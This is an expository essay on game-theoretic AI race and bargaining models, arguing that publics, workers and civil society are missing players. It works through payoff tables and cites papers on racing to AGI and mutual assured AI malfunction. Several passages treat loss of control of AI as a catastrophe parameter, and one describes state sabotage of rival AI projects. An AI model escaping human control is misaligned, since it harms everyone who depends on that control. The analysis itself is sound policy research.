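# Publics, workers and civil society as missing actors in AI race and bargaining models

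## Players, payoffs and background conditions in models of AI strategy

Strategic models of artificial intelligence (AI) are simplified, usually mathematical accounts of how rivals decide how fast to build AI and how much care to take. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use them to ask whether a race to build powerful AI is avoidable and what kind of agreement could slow it. The decision-makers in these models are nearly always the companies that develop AI or the states that compete over it. Voters, employees, people who bring lawsuits, neighbours of data centres and campaigners also try to influence AI development, but they are seldom decision-makers in the models. Judging whether that omission matters requires some vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

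### A two-by-two example

A *player* is an agent in a model that has its own aims and chooses among actions, taking into account what others will do. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good an outcome is by that player's standard.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between developing their next system carefully and developing it fast. The market is worth 10. If both work at the same pace, each expects half of it. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast company expects 8 and the careful one 2. Speed also brings a risk of an accident that would hurt both companies, whichever of them caused it. Let the expected cost of that accident be 1 to each company whenever at least one of them goes fast. Subtracting it gives these payoffs, with A's number first:

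| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A fast** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 4 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. Both going fast is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

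This game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, which ranks four payoffs from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (here 7), the reward for mutual cooperation (5), the punishment for mutual defection (4), and the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (1). The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised such a game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners.

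Now raise the expected cost of the accident from 1 to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

Going fast against a careful rival now brings 4, less than the 5 from staying careful, so careful–careful is a Nash equilibrium. Fast–fast is still one too, because a company that slowed down alone would fall from 1 to −2. A game with more than one equilibrium, in which the players want to match each other, is a *coordination game*; game theorists call this kind a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory doesn't predict which of the two outcomes will come about.

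With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the accident cost passes 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident that the other will, so the agreement depends mostly on verification. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the same rule, that everyone bears the accident cost if anyone speeds, to two countries.

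Writers disagree about which game describes AI competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the prisoner's dilemma model to people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argue that racing is not in a country's interest. A forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that if losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent.

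These results depend on whose losses the payoff table includes. The accident cost above covers only the two companies' losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the same choice explicitly in a much richer model of two firms, where a disaster's only effect is to end both firms' profits permanently. Other people's losses count only if they affect a firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that a slower pace would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of the wider social losses into account. The public's losses can therefore change the prediction even if the public is not a player in the model, as long as something such as a liability rule makes the firms take those losses into account.

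### Race models and bargaining models

The two companies above are in a *race model*, in which rivals gain by developing AI first and can speed up by taking less care. In a *bargaining model*, rivals divide something of value or agree on limits, and each compares the deal with having no deal.

Race models have two ancestors. One is the theory of arms races, which goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and tried to put the causes of war into equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. If x and y are two countries' levels of arms, then the first country's arms change at the rate

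dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and a matching equation governs the second. The term ky is the country's reaction to its rival's arms, g is a constant "grievance", and ax is "fatigue", the drag that a country's own armament places on further arming. Each equation is a *reaction function*, a rule that makes a party respond automatically, without aims or strategy of its own. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". After the Second World War the prisoner's dilemma became the other standard way to model an arms race, and it gave the two countries a choice to make. The second ancestor is the economics of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built one of the early models, in which firms decide how much to invest in research while rivals pursue the same innovation. In the 1980s economists let firms watch each other's progress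 and respond to it. AI modellers, among them Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, added a danger that the rivals create by racing.

Bargaining models come from the theory of war and negotiation. Conflict destroys value, so there is usually some division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10. If each expects to win half of it in a conflict but lose 2 in the fighting, each expects to end up with 3. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 3. The puzzle is why rivals sometimes fail to find one. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) showed how enemies with a shared interest in avoiding disaster can restrain each other. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared three ways for a state to slow an arms race (acting alone, bargaining tacitly and negotiating)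 and examined how bluffing and poor intelligence interfere. The same questions now arise about limits on AI.

Race and bargaining models usually treat each side, whether a state or a firm, as a *unitary actor*, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this as one limitation of their own two-state model. They point out that in the United States the governing party is also playing a game to keep power through a four-year presidential cycle, and its short-term moves may contradict what would be rational for the country over the long term. Exceptions include the two-level game, in which a government must reach a deal abroad that enough people at home will also accept.

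The complaint that race models leave out domestic actors predates models of AI races. A 1980s journal note, *Arms Races: External Security or Domestic Pressure?*, observed that the best-known formal theories all explained arms races by action and reaction between two nations. In *Richardson, Rationality, and Restrictive Models of Arms Races*, McGinnis (1991) wrote that much of the research building on Richardson's work paid "scant attention to domestic politics".

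Richardson's arms race model partly accounts for the home front through a fatigue term for each country, which he interpreted as the exhaustion of the people who pay for the arms. Arms levels stabilize if fatigue is strong enough relative to the countries' reactions to each other, and otherwise they can grow without limit. On his interpretation, then, public exhaustion can determine whether the race stabilizes, but the model represents it as a fixed number that no actor can change.

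### Four ways a group can stand in a model

A model can include a group as a player, as a constraint on a player, or as a parameter, or it can leave the group out. The first table, where the accident cost is 1 and both companies go fast, can illustrate the differences. Suppose Company A has a union whose members object to fast development because it means longer shifts and skipped safety checks, while Company B has no union.

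If the union is *absent*, the table does not change and both companies go fast. The modeller may still mention the union in an introduction.

A *parameter* is a fixed number in a model that no one in the model chooses. The modeller might treat strikes and resignations this way, by estimating what they would cost A if it went fast and subtracting that from its payoffs. If the cost is 1, A's payoffs from going fast drop from 7 and 4 to 6 and 3. These still exceed the 5 and 1 it would get by being careful, so both companies go fast. If the cost is 4, A is careful whatever B does. B still goes fast and gets 7, A gets 1, and the accident risk remains. People who oppose restraint by a single country or company worry about this outcome. But if both companies face the cost of 4, both are careful and each earns 5, which is more than the 4 each earned when neither faced the cost.

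A *constraint* removes an action. Suppose A has signed a collective agreement that forbids it to release a system before a staff safety review, and the review rules out the fast schedule. The modeller deletes the bottom row of the table, B goes fast, and the payoffs are 1 and 7, as with the heavy strike cost. The two treatments give different results when the stakes rise. If the market were worth 100 instead of 10, A would accept a strike cost of 4 to go fast, but a true constraint would still rule that out. Many real constraints are weaker than this. For example, a company may be able to break a contract and pay damages, in which case the contract is a price rather than a constraint.

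As a *player*, the union has aims and makes choices. Once A has announced a fast schedule, the union can strike, which lowers A's payoff by 4, or settle. If B goes fast, A gets 4 by going fast without a strike and 1 by being careful, so it would pay up to 3 to avoid the strike. If the members would accept a pay rise worth 2 in return for dropping their objection, A pays, goes fast and keeps 2, and both companies are racing again. A modeller who had entered the strike as a fixed loss of 4 would have wrongly predicted that A would be careful. A fixed loss also leaves out other choices the union could make, such as bluffing because its strike fund is empty, timing a walkout for the week of a launch, or helping the staff at B to organise, since its own members lose if A falls behind.

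Several published papers on AI mention the public or civil society without making them players. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls as evidence about a parameter, the perceived cost of losing control of AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, then models two sides, neither of which is the public. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, but the signatories have no part in the game that follows. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems behave in classic games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to speed up work on autonomous weapons. The minister's parliament and public are afraid,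 and prestige at home is one of the gains from pressing ahead, but only the minister and the rival state make choices in the game.

### Who is missing, and when it matters

*Publics* are the people affected by AI, or by decisions about it, in their roles as voters, customers, residents and litigants. The term is plural because people who live beside a data centre and people who use a chatbot may want quite different things. *Workers* include people who build AI, from research engineers to the contractors who label data, and people whose jobs AI changes. *Civil society* means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, charities, campaign groups and professional bodies.

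Publics, workers and civil society overlap. An engineer at an AI company also votes, and may belong to a union, which is both a body of workers and a part of civil society. Members of the same category also often disagree. For example, a building workers' union may welcome a data centre that a residents' association is fighting. Adding a single player called "society" that wants AI to slow down would therefore be a poor way to fix the models. It would be another unitary actor, and a less plausible one than a firm or a state, which at least has someone in charge.

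The basic criticism of existing models is that, by leaving out publics, workers and civil society, they may be wrong about what developers and states can do. A payoff table shows what a company would gain by going fast, but the company also needs willing staff, a site with electricity and government permission, and other people have some say over each of these. A model could therefore overestimate either racing or cooperation, for example by predicting a race that would stall for lack of permits or a treaty that no legislature would approve.

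Every model leaves things out, and Roussel and colleagues warn that extra detail can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. A group belongs in the model if adding it changes what the developers and states do, who comes out ahead, or how likely a disaster is, rather than only the story told about that outcome. A strike cost of 1 changes none of these. A strike cost of 4 at one company changes who wins but does not remove the accident risk, and the same cost at both companies ends the race.

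Past events may not show which kind of case one is looking at. Richardson cited the steep growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations, but Smith notes that pressure from arms industries inside each country could have produced the same curve even if the rivals had not reacted to each other. For the same reason, a slowdown that follows a hostile poll is weak evidence that public opinion caused it. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer or government, facing an organised group, did something that its rivalry with others gave it no reason to do.

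## How race models are built and where the public drops out

A modeller building a race model has to decide who makes the choices, what each of them wants and what happens when something goes wrong. The people a disaster would hurt may not be the people whose losses the model counts. Four models of AI races, dating from 2013 to 2026, show how much these two groups can differ. The same symbol can have different meanings across these models. For example, s stands for safety in the first and last, but for speed in the second.

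### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

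A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI developers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

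1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 0.6 for five. More information raises the risk for two teams at μ = 1 and e = 1, from 0.5 to about 0.67, whether the teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's.

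Only the teams have payoffs. A disaster that killed millions of bystanders and one that only ruined the winner's project would both score 0, which is 1 less than a win. Suppose a disaster lowered every team's payoff by a further 1, because courts made the teams pay damages or because the teams cared about the victims. The loss a team expects from cutting safety would then double, and the equilibrium safety level would be s = 2μ/(en). With μ and e still at 1, the risk would drop from 0.5 to zero for two teams and from 0.8 to 0.6 for five.

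When Armstrong and colleagues discuss remedies, they also leave out pressure from people outside the teams. They suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage, building trust between teams, merging teams and, in some conditions, keeping capabilities secret.

### A population of developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the single contest with a race of many rounds. In every round a developer acts SAFE or UNSAFE. Precautions cost c, and skipping them multiplies a developer's speed by s. Two developers share a market worth b in each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes the race first takes a large final prize. A follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, has the simplest version of the payoffs for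 one round. Here they are for the row developer, with numbers for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5:

| | Rival SAFE | Rival UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

UNSAFE has the higher payoff in both columns, but an unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its gains. For a developer that never takes precautions, the probability of this setback is p_r.

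Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than perfectly rational players. If everyone skips safety, developers earn s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. When the final prize dwarfs the income from each round, developers as a group therefore do better with everyone safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/s. But copying leads them to safety only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all developers would gain from safety but drift into skipping it. With five developers in each race, the zone extends up to 94 per cent.

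The "innovation zone" lies below 33 per cent, where the authors warn that regulation would reduce social welfare, meaning the developers' average payoff. The paper's abstract refers to a cost to society, but the average includes only developers. In a supplementary version with "collective" risk, a disaster caused by an unsafe developer also wipes out a share of its rivals' earnings, but nobody else loses anything. Han and colleagues argue in the follow-up that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone together. That is reasonable for a faulty product, but much less so for the kind of disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

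Counting outsiders could reverse the policy advice. If a developer's payoff in an all-safe population were one unit, and each setback also caused outsiders a loss of 3.5 units, safety would be better overall once the risk passed 10 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. Counting what users gain from getting products sooner would raise the threshold again. Whether a regulator should step in at a risk of 20 per cent therefore depends on whose gains and losses are included in the average.

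Users have a small part in the model. In each round, there is a fixed probability that someone discovers a developer has cut corners. Its products then go unused, and it earns nothing for that round. This matters most in slow races, where the final prize is far off. In some of these races, Han and colleagues find that closer monitoring makes developers more careful than is good for their average payoff. But nobody in the model decides to investigate or boycott. Han and colleagues leave people's trust in AI, which might affect how long the race lasts, to future work. In the follow-up, only rival developers can punish, by giving up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe competitor. They can do this by reporting the competitor to the authorities or the media, for example. The authorities and the media make no choices in this model, but they make some in later games.

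### What people did when they played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other. The table above gives the payoffs for each round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A company that won or tied then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending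 on the group.

The second and third columns below give each player's expected points in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice throughout. The last column shows how the participants behaved from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe share of actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

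In the two higher-risk groups, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned far more than a pair that always chose Unsafe, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat an always-safe rival by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, that one choice carried a risk of only 10 per cent, so the expected reward was about 99 points instead of 59.

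Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but participants did not. Each participant's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe either. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

The remaining findings come from exploratory analysis and need more caution. The strongest is that when a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who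 had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, bystanders lost nothing when a company cut corners, and nobody outside the competing pair could object. The researchers list the first point as a limitation, since they tested private risk and many real safety failures hurt other people. The experiment is evidence about how rivals react to each other, but it can't show whether players would slow down to spare third parties or because third parties pressured them.

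### Two countries and one shared cost

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the players are countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay c, the expected cost of a catastrophe. Country 1's expected payoffs are:

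| | Country 2 baseline | Country 2 accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Comparing the two cells in the left-hand column shows that accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this condition holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when c is larger it is a coordination game. Setting A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2 gives the two companies' payoffs in the introductory example, which is why that game became a coordination game when the accident cost passed 3.

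Both cells in the right-hand column contain −c, so the cost cancels out. Once the rival accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too, however terrible the catastrophe would be for its own citizens. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to create the whole risk, which Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing in later work. A domestic cost that fell only on the accelerating country would not cancel out.

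They also analyse a race that goes on for many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and in the meantime the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual care is stable when the interim return to a careful country exceeds what it would earn by accelerating alone, by more than

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

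With the numbers above and c = 1, the second bracket equals 2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the return on care must be only 0.22 higher per round, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it must be 2 higher. Customers presumably determine much of that return by choosing whether to pay for careful products, but in the model it is fixed.

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the choices of their firms. This removes the laboratories as decision-makers, and with them any employee who might refuse to go along. The paper mentions the public in its list of limitations, where it notes that fast development might cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall progress and shrink the advantage of coming first (a smaller A − B in the formula). It suggests adding private firms and more states as players in future.

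### When a state would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop racing towards superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Two pausing states still compete, and one eventually wins safely. The winner's probability of keeping control of what it has built, s, is 0.85 if it raced and 1 if it paused. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. Unlike the disaster in *Racing to the Precipice*, this outcome can be much worse than forgoing a win.

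The last ingredient is σ, which measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a small lead in speed nearly decides the race. For two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, and pausing while the rival races cuts it to 18. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1.

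Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and P is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 0.5 for equals. With W = 1, the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. If the rival races, a similar formula gives about 8.9. So if a state thinks losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, it races whatever its rival does. If it thinks losing control is more than 8.9 times as bad, it pauses whatever its rival does. In between, it does best to match its rival. A less lopsided prize makes pausing easier, because lowering W to 0.7 cuts the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

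Public opinion enters the model through C because C is the cost as the states perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from researchers, new government institutes for AI safety and several polls. In one 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In another from that year, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. The polls are weak evidence of a rise, since their questions differed and none compares answers over time. The respondents were also American, while the model uses a single C for both states.

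The paper acknowledges that public concern does not automatically become policy. For a poll to change C, a government has to share the voters' fear or be afraid of losing their votes. Elections would link public concern to policy, but the paper mentions them only under "nested games", one of the extensions it leaves for later.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In both these two-state models, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the parameter values, so the models alone cannot show which game the real race resembles.

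Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is often criticized in this debate, thought any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and tempting. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that model, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

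Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), take the opposite view. They argue that the danger of a race to superintelligence is itself enough to make each state prefer to cooperate if the other did. They don't think promises or penalties could create that preference, because no realistic commitment would outweigh the stakes once a state believes its survival depends on the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a third danger, that AI itself wins, to the two familiar dangers of losing an arms race and provoking a nuclear conflict. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, notes that developers are going fast but argues that this does not show that going fast is good for them. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call the competition a stag hunt, but because of what countries gain by cooperating on policy, governance and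 trade.

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assigns a payoff of zero if nobody builds superintelligence. Building it alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below V/(V + L), where V is the value of winning and L is the badness of losing control. When L is nine times V, this gives the essay's threshold of 10 per cent. When the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly the figure that defenders of racing have in mind.

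This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, although fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. RAND's condition includes it through A − B. The two differ because the models define restraint differently. In the essay, two sides that hold back build nothing, so neither can come second. In RAND's model, two careful countries still develop AGI, and each has an even chance of being second. People disagree about which game this is partly because they disagree about whether the alternative to racing is a ban or slower development.

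In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

The formula's result also depends on whose V and L go into it. A commenter on the forum essay pointed out that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author doubted that people in government think this way but allowed that company leaders might. If they do, leaders and citizens could face different games. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. A leader who rates losing control as exactly as bad as winning is good would build even if the rival held back. Citizens who rate it nine times as bad would want to hold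 back as long as the rival did. A model with one set of payoffs per side can represent only one of these views, which is usually presented as that of "the state".

### The public as a number

In these models the public is at most part of a parameter. It is included in c, the shared cost of catastrophe, or C, the cost of losing control as governments see it, or it might one day reduce A, the prize for coming first. Models with a regulator are similar. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide computing power between performance and safety, and who each bear their own cost if there is a disaster. A "principal" who wants more safety sets the price of computing power, and can bring the risk close to zero by subsidising one developer so heavily that the others cannot keep up. The principal comes nearest to representing the public interest,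 but it has no payoff of its own, and no voter or taxpayer can remove it.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states are certain to race when C, which reflects people's fears, is 1, but a mutual pause is stable when C is 2. However, C rises for both states at once, and the people whose fears it reflects cannot strike, sue, vote or bargain in the model.

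## Bargaining between states and the approval it needs at home

Even if two states would both rather pause than race, as they might in the model by Roussel and colleagues, they still have to agree on terms. Bargaining models deal with that step.

### The range of deals both states prefer

The standard bargaining model comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he worked out which settlements two states would both prefer to a destructive war, and why they might still fail to reach one.

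In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. If the prize is worth 1, A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 100, A would win a war over it 70 per cent of the time, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20, so both gain from any split that gives A between 60 and 80. This range is as wide as the damage to both sides combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

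Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on a deal within the range. The first is *private information*. If B has a secret weapon and thinks A would win only 40 per cent of the time, B will let A have at most 50, while A still insists on 60. B could tell A how strong it is, but a weak B would make the same claim to get a better deal, so A has reason to doubt it.

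The second is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both states but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in each of three years, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 70 per cent now to 20 per cent from the second year, as B grows stronger. By fighting now, A expects 200 (70 per cent of 300, minus 10). If A waits, B can offer it all 100 in the first year but will concede at most 50 in total over the last two (20 per cent of 200, plus 10). A does better by fighting, although a split of 210 to 90 over the three years would leave both states better off than war. B can't credibly promise to keep to that split once it is strong. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts of power like this one.

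Fearon treated each state as a unitary actor. In a footnote, he set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while the population bears the losses, though he thought such cases very important in practice. If the leaders of A and B each felt only 1 of the 10 that their country would lose, the range of deals they preferred to war would shrink from 60–80 to 69–71. The public also plays a minor part in his argument. A rival may not know how willing a population is to endure a long war, and the rise of nationalism made it harder for leaders to trade territory as eighteenth-century princes had done.

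### Sabotage as a substitute for promises

An AI system that gave one country overwhelming power would cause an extreme form of the sudden shift that creates commitment problems. The leading state could promise not to exploit its advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes that rivals would act before the leading state gained that advantage. It calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

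The players are states, and each can sabotage another's AI project. A state might start with spying, then try covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects such a response has little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat can hold rivals back without long treaty negotiations. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They do favour some agreements, including inspections, to keep the standoff stable.

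Voters and legislatures make no decisions in this strategy. It recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger the population. A chapter on political stability treats misinformation and job losses from automation as problems for governments to manage. In the strategy, the people affected do not restrict what their government can do abroad.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. The claims are that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence (70 per cent), that China would then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

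Delaney openly treats both countries as unified actors, but his third probability depends on the American public. He reasons that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that their government would still be accountable enough to settle. He also allows that giving way might look weak and that hawks could prevail. The overall probability would fall to about 13 per cent if public anger after an attack cut the third probability to 30 per cent, and would be about 34 per cent if fear of war raised it to 80 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on domestic politics, which Delaney does not model.

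Other critics question different steps. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could slow AI but doubts that it could stop AI permanently. It also warns of military escalation if data centres became so secure that only missiles could threaten them. Fearon himself, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AGI would produce the decisive shift in power. He argues that a country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities remains very dangerous to invade, however advanced the attacker's AI. If he is right, the commitment problem is much less severe, although Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders may attack because of what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

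### Agreements to hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* also models two rational states but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. It expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing, so it should hold back if q is above 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If each state got 3 from it instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 1/2.

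Katzke and Futerman treat citizens mainly as victims. One of their three arguments against racing is that a project built quickly and secretly, without public input, would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy in the country that won. They also say that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than a lack of technical means to verify it, but their model includes no voters, parties or legislatures that could supply or withhold that will.

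In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how such an agreement might end. He assumes China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new international organisation would specify when the cap could rise. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Since he assumes the signatories can't switch off each other's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation.

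Finke gives public opinion one sentence, saying that support for limits looks plausible in the United States and Britain but that there is little data for most countries. He pays more attention to companies, which he expects to work hard to meet the conditions for raising the cap, whether or not doing so serves the conditions' purpose. They could also lobby governments when the agreement came up for renewal. He does not discuss whether legislatures would approve the agreement. His design might make approval harder, because they would be voting on a cap before anyone had written the conditions for raising it.

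### The second negotiation

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a deal made abroad (the first level) also needs approval at home (the second). That approval can be a formal vote or the cooperation of a ministry, an army or a trade union. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval in a country its *win-set*. A deal has to fall within both countries' win-sets.

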